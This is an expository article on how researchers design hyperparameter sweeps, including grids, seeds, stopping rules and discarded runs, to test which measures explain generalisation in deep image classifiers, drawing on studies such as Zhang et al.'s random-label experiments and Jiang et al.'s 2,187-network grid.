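# Using hyperparameter sweeps to study what drives generalisation in deep networks

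## Why researchers train many networks to explain generalisation

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. In image classification, training adjusts the weights using labelled pictures, one small batch at a time, until the network labels most or all of them correctly. The training error is the share of these pictures that the network still mislabels. The test error is the share it mislabels among pictures from the same source that were not used in training. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error, so it equals the test error when the network makes no mistakes on its training data.

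Before training a network, a researcher chooses its hyperparameters, such as the depth (how many layers), the width (how many units in each layer), the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the weights) and the batch size (how many examples go into each adjustment). Different choices often lead to networks that fit the training data equally well but perform very differently on new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained the three networks below on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. Inception is a convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns. The multilayer perceptron is a plain stack of three layers of 512 units.

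| Network | Parameters | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | true | 100% | 85.75% | 14.25 points |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1,735,178 | true | 100% | 52.39% | 47.61 points |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% | 90.22 points |

The two networks trained on true labels have the same training accuracy, but their test accuracies differ by 33 points. Researchers who study generalisation want to know which property of a trained network explains such a difference.

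### Why counting parameters fails

Classical guarantees based on network size are too weak to explain why these networks generalise. Classical learning theory ties the generalisation gap to the richness of the whole family of functions that a model could represent. A common measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For networks of this kind, it grows roughly with the number of parameters times the depth (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017, *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*). A guarantee based on it needs about as many training examples as parameters, but the small Inception has 33 parameters for every training image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, even 72 units in a fully connected first layer are too many for such a guarantee (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017, *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization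 Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*).

Parameter counts also fail to rank networks by how well they generalise, which even a bound too loose to give a useful guarantee might do. The perceptron has 5% more parameters than Inception, but its generalisation gap is more than three times as large. Neyshabur and colleagues also point out that adding hidden units to a network can lower its test error while its training error stays the same, so a higher parameter count sometimes goes with a smaller gap.

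In the random-label experiment, shown in the last row of the table, Zhang and colleagues kept the images, architecture and hyperparameters but replaced every training label with a random one, which removed any relation between image and label. The network still reached 100% training accuracy, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. Test accuracy fell to chance. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a bigger Inception network fitted random labels on 95.20% of the training images. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were corrupted, test error rose steadily with the corrupted share while training error stayed at zero. Two networks can therefore have the same architecture, parameter count, hyperparameters and training error but gaps between training and test accuracy of 14 and 90 points, so those properties alone cannot explain the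 difference.

This removes more than parameter counts from the list of explanations. Rademacher complexity, another classical yardstick, is the quantity

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \sigma_2 h(x_2) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}\,\right]$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are random labels of +1 or −1 and $\mathcal{H}$ is the family of functions. It measures how well the best member of the family can match pure noise on the $n$ training inputs. If networks fit random labels perfectly, it is about 1, its maximum, and the bound that follows from it is trivial. Uniform stability, the sensitivity of a training algorithm to the replacement of one example, does not depend on the labels at all, so it cannot separate the first row from the third. Deliberate regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, does not fill the hole. Random cropping of the images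 together with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. That is worth having, but it is a tenth of the difference between Inception and the perceptron.

Not everyone thinks the experiment called for new theory. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did", because older frameworks already cover models that can represent almost anything, as long as they favour some solutions over others. The dispute is mostly about how surprising the result was. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still presents it as proof that expressive power alone explains nothing, and says an informative account must add margins, norms, compression, priors, the geometry of the data or the bias of the training algorithm. On both views, generalisation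 depends on which solution training finds, which leaves many possible explanations.

### Three ways to compare candidate explanations

Most candidate explanations rely on a generalisation measure (sometimes called a "complexity measure"), a number computed from the trained network, its training data or its training run that should rise with the generalisation gap. One such measure is the total size of the weights. Another is sharpness, the amount by which the training loss rises when a researcher perturbs the trained weights. The loss is a smooth substitute for error that training minimises.

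Measures may not use held-out data because they are meant to explain generalisation. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) treats a measure as a theory that predicts the effect of changes to an experiment. Explanations based on VC dimension ignore nearly every detail of the experiment and predict badly. Error on held-out examples estimates test error accurately, but the estimate depends on every detail of one set of weights and doesn't explain why they work. A satisfying theory has to depend on more detail than VC dimension does and less than held-out error does.

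Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, describe three ways to compare generalisation measures. A researcher can prove a bound from the measure and check how tight it is, add the measure to the training objective and see whether networks improve, or train many networks and see whether the measure correlates with their generalisation gaps. They chose the third, and their reasons for not using the other two are sound, though the one about bounds needs updating.

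A generalisation bound is a theorem stating that, with high probability over the draw of the training set, test error is at most some number $B$. If $B$ depends on the measure, the proof links measure and error without relying on correlation. But a bound of 100% or more is vacuous, since every classifier satisfies it, and Jiang and colleagues judged almost all bounds vacuous for the networks in use in 2019. Dziugaite and Roy had found an exception with PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution around the trained solution. The bound grows with the divergence between that distribution and one fixed before seeing the data. On a two-class version of MNIST, their bounds on test error were 16–22%, while the error measured on held-out data was about 3%.

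Bounds have since become much tighter, but a tight bound need not explain generalisation. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Than and Phan (2025) report an error bound of 0.3 for a large ImageNet network whose validation error is 0.2. Their general theorem depends on the network's error in each region of the input space, which nobody can compute exactly. The computable version replaces those terms with counts of training examples per region, and they recommend it for certifying a network rather than for understanding generalisation. With error as the loss, that version depends on the network only through its training error, so the Inception and the perceptron above, both at 100% training accuracy, would get the same bound.

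Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found a related problem in a family of tight bounds for compressed copies of networks. The compressed copy has a high training error, which rises with the size of the training set until it tracks the test error. The complexity term, which is meant to explain generalisation, stays almost flat as the training set grows, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The bound is therefore tight largely because the compressed copy fits the training data poorly.

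The most recent result takes a different approach and gets closer to an explanation. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound within 8.0 points of the test error of a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The bound relies on held-out labels, because the method trains on four fifths of the training set and checks on the remaining fifth whether images of the same class lie close together in the network's last hidden layer. The paper's better evidence about causes comes from an intervention. When the researchers deliberately destroyed this clustering, generalisation disappeared while training accuracy stayed at 100%. That experiment would be informative even if the bound were loose.

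Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why adding a measure to the training objective can fail as an experiment on what drives generalisation. The extra term may make optimisation harder, in which case a poor result is not evidence against the measure. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, also favours some solutions over others even when the objective does not. If it already keeps the measure low, penalising the measure changes little even when the measure matters, and researchers cannot turn this bias off to run a control.

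An effective penalty also does not prove that the quantity it penalises explains generalisation. Weight decay often improves test performance, but in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn against concluding from this that the weight norm is an explanation. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the norm a great deal but leaves every prediction, and therefore generalisation, unchanged. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method designed to find flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found that networks trained with this method, weight decay or data augmentation often ended up sharper than networks trained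 without these techniques, yet did better on test data.

Researchers can test whether a measure correlates with generalisation without a proof or a change to the training objective, but they need networks that generalise differently. If every network had a generalisation gap of 14 points, no measure could correlate with the gap. Researchers therefore vary the hyperparameters to produce networks that all fit the training data but differ on new data. How informative the correlation is depends on how they vary them.

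### What goes wrong when only one setting varies

Large-batch training is the standard example. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks on image and speech data, each with batches of 256 examples and again with batches holding 10% of the training set. They ran every combination from five random starting points and trained until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness they searched a small box $\mathcal{C}_\epsilon$ around the trained weights $x$ for the highest training loss $f$ and computed

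$$\phi = \frac{\max_{y \in \mathcal{C}_\epsilon} f(x+y) - f(x)}{1 + f(x)} \times 100.$$

Keskar and colleagues trained a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, using small and large batches. Training accuracy was above 99% with both. Test accuracy was 63.08% with small batches and 57.81% with large ones, while sharpness was 12.83 with small batches and 421.84 with large ones. All six networks showed the same pattern, with sharpness one to two orders of magnitude higher for large batches. Keskar and colleagues use "generalization gap" to mean how much lower test accuracy is with large batches than with small ones, rather than test error minus training error. They concluded that large batches generalise worse because they lead to sharp solutions.

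Two causal explanations fit these numbers equally well. In one, a larger batch makes the solution sharper, and the sharpness makes the network worse on new data. In the other, sharpness has no effect on performance, and batch size is a confounder: a larger batch makes the solution sharper and separately makes the network worse on new data. The explanations differ only in what would happen if sharpness changed while batch size stayed fixed, and a comparison of two batch sizes doesn't include that case.

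Keskar and colleagues ran one experiment in that direction. They trained with small batches for 100 epochs (passes through the data), saved the weights after each one, and restarted large-batch training from every saved point. Runs restarted after only a few small-batch epochs gained no test accuracy, and their sharpness stayed high. All the restarted runs used the same large batch size, but a single setting, the length of the small-batch warm-up, still controlled both test accuracy and sharpness.

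There is evidence for the separate route. A network trained on CIFAR gets about 195 weight updates per epoch with batches of 256, but only ten with batches of 10% of the data. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes later work that traced the worse generalisation of large-batch training to this small number of updates and removed the gap completely by adjusting the number. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes that small-batch training had also been seen to end farther from the initial weights. Sharpness, the number of updates and the distance from the initial weights all change with batch size, so in a sweep over batch size alone, any of them will look like an explanation for differences in generalisation.

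The correlation between sharpness and generalisation can reverse depending on what is varied across the networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reproduces the batch-size result on MNIST, with larger batches giving sharper solutions and lower test accuracy. When the size of the training set varies instead, the flatter solutions generalise worse.

Dziugaite and colleagues use a much simpler model, the support vector machine, to show how a measure can track the generalisation gap without affecting it. A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary. Among all boundaries that classify the training data correctly, it picks the one with the widest margin, which is equivalent to finding the shortest weight vector that meets a fixed margin requirement. Its test error has a proven upper bound that grows with the length of this vector. But doubling the vector after training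 doubles the bound without changing any prediction, so the test error stays the same. The data and the training rule together determine the length, which is informative as long as nobody changes it directly.

### Random labels and ordinary settings

Early studies often used random labels to produce networks that generalise differently. Neyshabur and colleagues trained one convolutional architecture on subsets of CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, and compared four measures based on the size of the weights. All four were higher for random labels, and the difference grew with the size of the training set. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) drew the share of random labels for each run from the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and found that a rescaled form of sharpness tended to rise with that share.

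A useful measure should at least distinguish memorised noise from real learning, so the test is fair as a minimum. But it is easy, because the contrast is so large, and artificial, because practitioners choose between settings such as learning rates, not between true and random labels. Jiang and colleagues object that random labels change the dataset itself, so conclusions may not carry over to typical training. This test, too, varies only one factor, the share of random labels. Zhang and colleagues found that training takes longer as that share rises, so a measure that only tracks the length of training would pass.

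The remedy is to vary several ordinary settings at once. If a collection contains networks with different batch sizes, learning rates and depths, a researcher can compare networks with the same batch size and check whether the sharper ones still have larger gaps. If they do, batch size cannot be causing the agreement between sharpness and gap. Any common cause must then be the learning rate or the depth, and the researcher can hold each of those fixed in turn. Jiang and colleagues varied seven hyperparameters in this way, in a grid of 2,187 networks, and called their method only a "small step" towards causal claims. Cheng and colleagues also vary hyperparameters and optimisers, and do not use random labels.

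Training varied networks helps explain generalisation only if the analysis accounts for what made them differ. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) includes networks fine-tuned on ImageNet with and without mixup, which trains on blends of two images. Mixup shifts both the generalisation gap and the scale of the measures, so the paper reports correlations separately for each recipe. Pooling the networks could make a measure look good or bad merely because of how many of them had used mixup.

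## Choosing which settings to vary and over what range

To get networks that differ in a single setting, researchers usually pick a few values for each hyperparameter and train a network at every combination, which is called a full grid. The choice of hyperparameters and values determines which explanations the sweep can test and which networks the results apply to.

### The grid of 2,187 networks

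Jiang and colleagues built the grid on which Dziugaite and colleagues later based theirs. Its networks resemble Network-in-Network, a compact convolutional design that stacks identical blocks. Each block has three layers. The first detects patterns in 3×3 patches of its input, and the other two recombine the results at each position. Each block ends with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at every training step. Depth is the number of blocks, and width is the number of channels (separate pattern detectors) in each layer.

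| Hyperparameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 |
| Dropout probability | 0, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Depth (blocks) | 2, 4, 8 |
| Width (channels) | 192, 384, 768 |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp |
| Learning rate | SGD: 0.1, 0.032, 0.01; Adam and RMSProp: 0.001, 0.00032, 0.0001 |
| Weight decay | SGD and Adam: 0, 0.0001, 0.0005; RMSProp: 0, 0.0001, 0.0003 |

Jiang and colleagues varied seven hyperparameters over three values each, giving 3<sup>7</sup> = 2,187 combinations. They trained a network with each combination on CIFAR-10, stopping at a fixed training loss. They did this five times, for a total of 10,935 networks, and also ran the experiment on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. For any one hyperparameter, each of the five runs contains 729 groups of three networks that differ only in that hyperparameter.

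The learning rates depend on the optimiser because Adam and RMSProp rescale the step for every weight, and a rate that suits plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rarely suits them. Jiang and colleagues tuned the values for each optimiser and kept three options for each, so "learning rate" in this grid means high, middle or low for the given optimiser. Switching from SGD to Adam while holding the other grid settings fixed also changes the learning rate by a factor of 100. This compares two sensibly tuned optimisers, which is probably what a practitioner wants to know.

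The same problem arises with width. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026), a paper on networks that take the weights of other networks as input, notes that the best learning rate usually differs between widths, and its experiments include a set of networks with a separate hyperparameter search at each width. Jiang and colleagues used the same rates at every width and depth. If a rate suits the narrow networks better than the wide ones, some of the apparent effect of width is an effect of tuning. Tuning each width separately removes that problem, but then the learning rate changes along with the width. A report of a sweep should state which approach was used.

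### Why all the networks use batch normalisation and none uses data augmentation

Jiang and colleagues kept some settings fixed because varying them would have spoiled the comparison. One was batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and spread over the current batch. They used it in every network because they found that they needed it to reach a low training loss reliably, and because modern networks commonly use some form of normalisation. Without it, whole regions of the grid might have failed to train, leaving gaps in the matched groups. Before computing any measure, they merged each normalisation step into the convolution before it. This keeps the network's predictions the same and puts its weights in a standard form, which matters since rescaling the weights can change sharpness without changing the network's behaviour.

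Results from such a grid apply to networks with batch normalisation. Cheng and colleagues trained several architectures with and without normalisation, and found only one set of networks that none of their explanations fitted well. That set was trained without normalisation.

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of the images, such as random crops. Jiang and colleagues gave three reasons for leaving it out:

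- Networks trained with augmentation often could not fit the training data completely. Keeping only the combinations that could would have shrunk the grid a great deal.
- Augmented networks nearly always generalise better and also tend to end with a higher training loss. A measure that merely reflects training loss could then rank an augmented network against an ordinary one correctly, having detected nothing except the augmentation.
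- Altered copies of one image are not independent samples, and most generalisation theory assumes independent samples.

Dziugaite and colleagues left augmentation out too, because it had kept networks from consistently reaching a low loss.

Leaving out augmentation makes the experiments less realistic, since it is a standard part of training image classifiers. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) varied it in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. One of their collections consists of 56 vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) trained from scratch on ImageNet with different strengths of augmentation and weight decay, and with or without random dropping of units and layers. They always computed sharpness on the same training images without augmentation, and repeated the computation with rescaled network outputs,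 which makes networks with different training losses easier to compare. These steps reduce the problem that Jiang and colleagues described but do not remove it, because augmentation still changes both how closely a network fits the original images and how well it generalises.

### Grids built for other questions

Dziugaite and colleagues kept the Network-in-Network design and varied the learning rate (five values from 0.001 to 0.01), depth (2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 blocks), width (200, 250, 300, 350 or 400 channels), training set size (6,250, 12,500, 25,000 or 50,000 images) and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). They trained each of the 1,000 combinations with ten seeds, and 300 of the resulting 10,000 networks failed to fit the training data well enough. All the networks used SGD with momentum, without dropout or weight decay.

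They also left out residual connections, which pass a block's input directly to its output, because many generalisation bounds may not apply to networks that have them. The measures under test thus limited which networks the researchers could train. Because the most successful architectures have residual connections, the trained networks are less like those in practical use.

The two grids overlap little, although they look alike. Jiang and colleagues use SGD learning rates from 0.01 to 0.1, and Dziugaite and colleagues use rates from 0.001 to 0.01, so the grids share one learning rate. Width varies by a factor of four in one grid and two in the other. Two thirds of the networks in Jiang and colleagues' grid use dropout.

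Cheng and colleagues replaced the single large grid with twelve small sweeps, eight on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. Each sweep fixes the dataset, architecture and optimiser and varies learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum across at least 48 networks. The architectures include residual networks and vision transformers, and the ranges differ between them because some architectures train stably at settings where others do not. They trained 590 networks and kept the 455 that reached a low enough training loss. A full grid with three values for each of the four hyperparameters would need 81 networks, so a sweep of 48 is coarse. It either gives some hyperparameter only two values or skips some combinations.

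Cheng and colleagues then pooled some of the sweeps to see whether an explanation also holds across architectures. Andriushchenko and colleagues never compare different architectures, because a network of another width or depth has a different set of weights and so a different loss surface. That is a good reason not to expect sharpness to work across architectures. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) follows them, varying learning rate, optimiser and weight decay within one architecture at a time. But practitioners also choose depth and width, and those choices affect generalisation. As Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge, a sweep within one architecture is an easier test than one that also varies depth and width.

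### What makes a grid informative

A sweep should produce networks with high training accuracy and widely spread generalisation gaps. Zhang and Louis observe that test performance usually changes little under modest changes to network size, hyperparameters or optimiser. A researcher who varies the learning rate only between 0.010 and 0.012 will therefore mostly be ranking networks by noise. In the grid of Jiang and colleagues, the networks that met the loss threshold had training accuracy above 99% and a wide range of gaps.

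A sweep can produce large differences in test accuracy and still be poorly suited to studying generalisation. Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022), in *Model Zoos*, trained populations of small networks on several image datasets, each for a fixed number of epochs. Their MNIST grid with random seeds varies initialisation, activation function, optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and dropout. Its average accuracy was 79.9%, with a standard deviation of 30.7 percentage points. Because MNIST is an easy task, these figures mean that some networks barely learned anything. Such a population suits the study of failed training, but differences in how well the networks fit their training data would obscure any difference in generalisation.

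The settings should also be ones that people use. Jiang and colleagues, for example, chose seven hyperparameters that practitioners commonly adjust. But a full grid still contains combinations that few people would choose, and an average over the grid gives each the same weight as a popular one.

Every hyperparameter in the grid should change the generalisation gap by more than training noise does. Jiang and colleagues checked this for each of theirs in two ways. First, they ranked the networks by the effect practitioners expect from the hyperparameter, such as a smaller gap for deeper networks, and used Kendall's tau to compare this ranking with the observed one. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Second, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or two percentage points, to the true gaps and used tau to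 compare the resulting ranking with the true one. A low score on the second check means that the gaps along that hyperparameter are close together relative to two percentage points.

| Hyperparameter | Expected to give the smallest gap | Match with expected order | Score of the true gap plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | highest | 0.969 | 0.657 |
| Depth | deepest | 0.909 | 0.717 |
| Weight decay | highest | 0.735 | 0.388 |
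| Learning rate | highest | 0.733 | 0.536 |
| Batch size | smallest | 0.652 | 0.380 |
| Width | widest | 0.171 | 0.360 |
| Optimiser | SGD, then Adam, then RMSProp | −0.055 | 0.374 |

Dropout and depth have large effects on the generalisation gap, in a consistent direction. Batch size and weight decay have smaller effects, mostly in the expected direction. Width and optimiser change the gap about as much as batch size does, but in no consistent direction. Either their effects depend on the other settings or much of the difference is noise, and one run per setting is not enough to tell which.

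Dziugaite and colleagues ran each setting ten times and removed comparisons where the difference in generalisation was too small to distinguish from noise. Of the 4,000 environments (pairs of settings that differ in one hyperparameter) in which width changed, only 328, or 8.2%, remained. They attributed this to the networks being so large that extra width hardly mattered. If they had kept all 4,000, the width results would have consisted mostly of attempts to predict random differences.

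### How many seeds to use

A grid without repeats gives no estimate of the noise between runs. *Do Larger Fully Connected Neural Networks Generalize Better?* (2026) compares two architectures at two learning rates and two strengths of weight penalty, with one training run for each of the eight configurations and no fixed seed. If one architecture does better by half a point at some setting, a second run could reverse the order. The larger architecture also has about 5.9 times as many parameters and differs from the smaller in both depth and width, so even a clear difference in performance would not show whether depth or width was responsible.

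The number of seeds a sweep needs depends on the task. Schürholt and colleagues trained small networks with one fixed set of hyperparameters and 1,000 seeds on each of several datasets. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.9 percentage points on MNIST and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, but 8.0 on SVHN. Before the main sweep, a researcher can train perhaps ten networks at one typical setting, varying only the seed, and choose ranges that change the generalisation gap by clearly more than the standard deviation across those networks.

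Researchers can also choose whether to use the same seeds at every setting. Schürholt and colleagues built one set of grids with ten newly drawn seeds at every setting and another that reused seeds 1 to 10 throughout. With shared seeds, two networks that differ only in learning rate start from the same weights, so a difference between them cannot come from their starting weights. However, such networks may follow similar paths early in training, and the population is less varied. Dziugaite and colleagues did not pair runs by seed. For each environment, they compared all ten runs at one setting with all ten at the other, which gives 100 comparisons from only 20 separate runs.

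### Full grids and random sampling

Instead of using a grid, researchers can draw every hyperparameter at random from a chosen range for each run. *Classifying the classifier* (2020) describes 13,000 training runs of this kind, with convolutional networks of 6 to 10 layers. Random sampling covers each range more finely. A grid of 243 networks with three learning rates tests only those three, whereas 243 random draws can include 243 different rates. Researchers can also add a hyperparameter to a random sample without training more networks, whereas adding one with three values to a full grid triples its size.

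Two randomly sampled settings almost never differ in only one hyperparameter. To separate the effect of learning rate from that of depth, the researcher therefore has to fit a statistical model of how the hyperparameters affect generalisation, and the conclusion depends on that model being right. In a grid, the researcher can compare networks that share a depth, which is a strong reason to prefer a grid for testing whether a hyperparameter is a confounder. A compromise is to draw starting settings at random and then train, for each one, a few extra networks that change one hyperparameter at a time. This keeps the matched pairs and covers the ranges more finely than a grid does, but most combinations of changes go untested.

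With either method, the results apply to the population that the researcher sampled. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found that none of their measures predicted the effect of depth much better than chance on average, while Jiang and colleagues had found several that did. Dziugaite and colleagues give different hyperparameters and ranges as one reason for the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues found that a pair of measures ordered the networks well within each of four architectures but much worse when they pooled the four.

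A hyperparameter that stays fixed throughout a sweep cannot confound comparisons within it, but the sweep gives no evidence about whether a measure tracks that hyperparameter's effect or whether the results would hold at another value. Jiang and colleagues list such limits for their own grid, which covers only image classification with fairly small convolutional networks on two datasets.

### Spending a budget of 243 runs

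A researcher with enough compute for 243 training runs could vary five hyperparameters with three values each (3<sup>5</sup> = 243 settings) and train each setting once. They could instead vary four hyperparameters (3<sup>4</sup> = 81 settings) and train each setting with three seeds.

| | Five hyperparameters, one seed | Four hyperparameters, three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 243 | 81 |
| Pairs of settings that differ in one hyperparameter | 1,215 | 324 |
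| Runs at each setting | 1 | 3 |
| Direct estimate of seed noise | none | from 81 groups of three runs |

The first design covers a broader population and allows the researcher to check one more possible confounder. The second makes each comparison more reliable. If the gap varies between seeds with standard deviation $s$, the difference between two settings, each averaged over $k$ seeds, has a standard deviation of

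$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation across seeds, $s$, is 0.5 points and the true generalisation gaps of two settings differ by one point. If the noise is normally distributed, single runs rank the two settings wrongly about 8% of the time, and averages of three runs do so less than 1% of the time. If the true difference is only 0.2 points, the error rates are 39% for single runs and 31% for averages of three. Averaging three seeds helps much less when the difference is tiny, so the researcher would do better to widen the range in that case.

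The choice between more settings and more seeds also depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. A score averaged over hundreds of pairs of settings is fairly stable even with one run per setting. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their experiment five times, the measures' scores varied very little compared with their size. A claim about one particular pair, for example that a measure fails when depth goes from two blocks to three, depends on only the few runs at those settings, so it needs more seeds. Dziugaite and colleagues wanted to make claims about particular pairs, so they used their 10,000 runs to test 1,000 settings with ten seeds each. Jiang and colleagues used a similar number to test 2,187 settings with five seeds each.

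Varying too few hyperparameters brings back the confounding that spoils a sweep over a single setting. *ASAM* (2021), which tests a version of sharpness that does not change when the weights are rescaled, varies batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout. The best hyperparameter to drop is one that barely changes the generalisation gap, as Dziugaite and colleagues found for width. Removing a hyperparameter with three values frees two thirds of the runs for extra seeds or for another hyperparameter.

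Training small networks takes a modest amount of computing. *Hyper-Representations* (2024) reports that each population in a collection of 50,360 networks took between three hours and three days to train on machines with up to 64 processors. A researcher with no budget for training can start from existing runs. Dziugaite and colleagues have published a file with the configuration, generalisation measures and generalisation error of all their networks. That is enough to test a new way of scoring measures, but computing a new measure that depends on the trained weights would still require training the networks again.

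## Deciding when to stop training and which runs to keep

Every sweep needs a rule for when to stop each run. The simplest is a fixed number of epochs, but this adds a confounder, because some settings make a network learn faster than others. After 100 epochs, a network with a suitable learning rate may fit every training image while one with a very low rate still mislabels a tenth of them.

Suppose one network trains faster and reaches 100% training accuracy and 85% test accuracy, while a slower one reaches 90% and 80%. The slower network appears to generalise better because its generalisation gap is 10 points rather than 15, although it does worse on new images. Any measure that tracks how closely a network fits its training data would rank the two gaps correctly, and many measures do track this. The margin, which is how far the score for the correct class exceeds the best score for any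 other class, tends to grow as the training loss falls. The sharpness, or curvature, of the loss surface usually shrinks as a network becomes more confident, so it can also be a proxy for training loss.

When Jiang and colleagues stopped training after a fixed number of epochs or iterations, the networks that trained faster fitted the training data more closely, and the training loss alone could predict generalisation very well. This helps little to explain why networks generalise, because the loss mostly reflects how far each run had got.

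### Stopping every network at the same loss

Jiang and colleagues trained each network until its cross-entropy reached 0.01. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the average over the training images of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 99% on every image has a cross-entropy of about 0.01. They discarded the runs that never reached 0.01, which were under 5% of the total.

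They could have stopped at a fixed training error instead, since networks with the same cross-entropy usually had very similar training errors. They preferred cross-entropy because training error fluctuates more during training and cannot be used to compare networks once it reaches zero. If one network gives the correct class a probability of 60% on every image and another gives it 99.9%, both have a training error of zero, but their cross-entropies are 0.51 and 0.001. Dziugaite and colleagues also trained to a fixed cross-entropy, and chose a level at which the training error was zero, so the slower network in the example above could not benefit from its poor fit.

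Networks trained to the same loss usually train for different lengths of time. Jiang and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold after 60,000 iterations and again after 90,000, so a network that reached a loss of 0.01 before the first cut never trained at the lower rate. Those 60,000 iterations amount to 38 epochs with batches of 32 and 154 epochs with batches of 128. A researcher cannot hold both the loss and the length of training constant, so Jiang and colleagues fixed the loss and tested the number of iterations as a generalisation measure.

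### The differences in loss that remained

Jiang and colleagues estimated the loss from 100 randomly chosen minibatches, because repeatedly calculating it on all 50,000 images would have taken too much compute. As a result, the true losses when training stopped were spread around 0.01, with a long tail.

These small differences were still related to generalisation. Cross-entropy scored Ψ = 0.147, where Ψ is the average agreement, from −1 to 1, between a measure's ranking and the ranking by gap among networks that differ in one hyperparameter. This average combines larger effects that partly cancel. The score was 0.440 among networks that differed only in batch size and 0.390 among those that differed only in depth. For dropout it was −0.402, because networks with more dropout tended to end with a higher loss and a smaller gap. The batch-size score is higher than the 0.380 scored by the true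 gap with noise added.

With a leftover correlation of this size, a measure that scores 0.15 in this grid may reflect only the remaining differences in loss. Researchers can guard against this by computing the final loss on the whole training set and scoring it alongside the other measures, as Jiang and colleagues did.

### A collection without equal loss

*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) introduced DEMOGEN, an earlier public set of 756 trained networks that shows what happens without this control. According to *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021), it contains 216 Network-in-Network models and 216 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, and 324 residual networks trained on CIFAR-100. The networks differ in width, learning rate, weight decay, type of normalisation and use of data augmentation.

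DEMOGEN is meant for predicting the size of the generalisation gap rather than for ranking networks. A researcher computes a measure for each network and fits a linear regression to predict the gap from it. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) used margins at several layers, rescaled to make them comparable, and reported an accurate fit. A scatter plot in Google Research's *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Neural Networks* shows predicted gaps close to the actual ones for the CIFAR-100 networks.

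It is hard to say how much of this accuracy comes from the margins themselves. Jiang and colleagues point out that the networks in DEMOGEN did not train to the same cross-entropy and can have vastly different training errors, so some of the margin's predictive power may come from how closely each network fitted its data. The regression could also do well by recognising networks trained with augmentation, a risk that Jiang and colleagues avoided in their later grid by leaving augmentation out. These problems matter less if the aim is only to forecast how similar networks will generalise, since a confounded predictor can still be accurate. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) lists unequal training accuracy as one difference between DEMOGEN and PGDL, a later competition in which entrants ranked networks by their generalisation gaps.

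### What discarding runs can do to a correlation

When training stops at a fixed loss, some runs never reach it. Dropping them can bias the results, because whether a run reaches that loss is itself an outcome of training. If the measure and the generalisation gap are both related to reaching it, the remaining runs can show a correlation that the full set lacks.

Consider a hypothetical sweep of 400 networks in which sharpness and the generalisation gap are unrelated. Half the networks are flat and half are sharp, and each half contains 100 networks with a small gap and 100 with a large one. Suppose that heavy regularisation produces the small gaps but also slows training, and that sharp solutions are harder to reach. Both effects hinder the 100 sharp networks with small gaps, and 80 of them miss the threshold and drop out.

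| Networks | Trained | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, small gap | 100 | 100 |
| Flat, large gap | 100 | 100 |
| Sharp, small gap | 100 | 20 |
| Sharp, large gap | 100 | 100 |
| Share of flat networks with a large gap | 50% | 50% |
| Share of sharp networks with a large gap | 50% | 83% |

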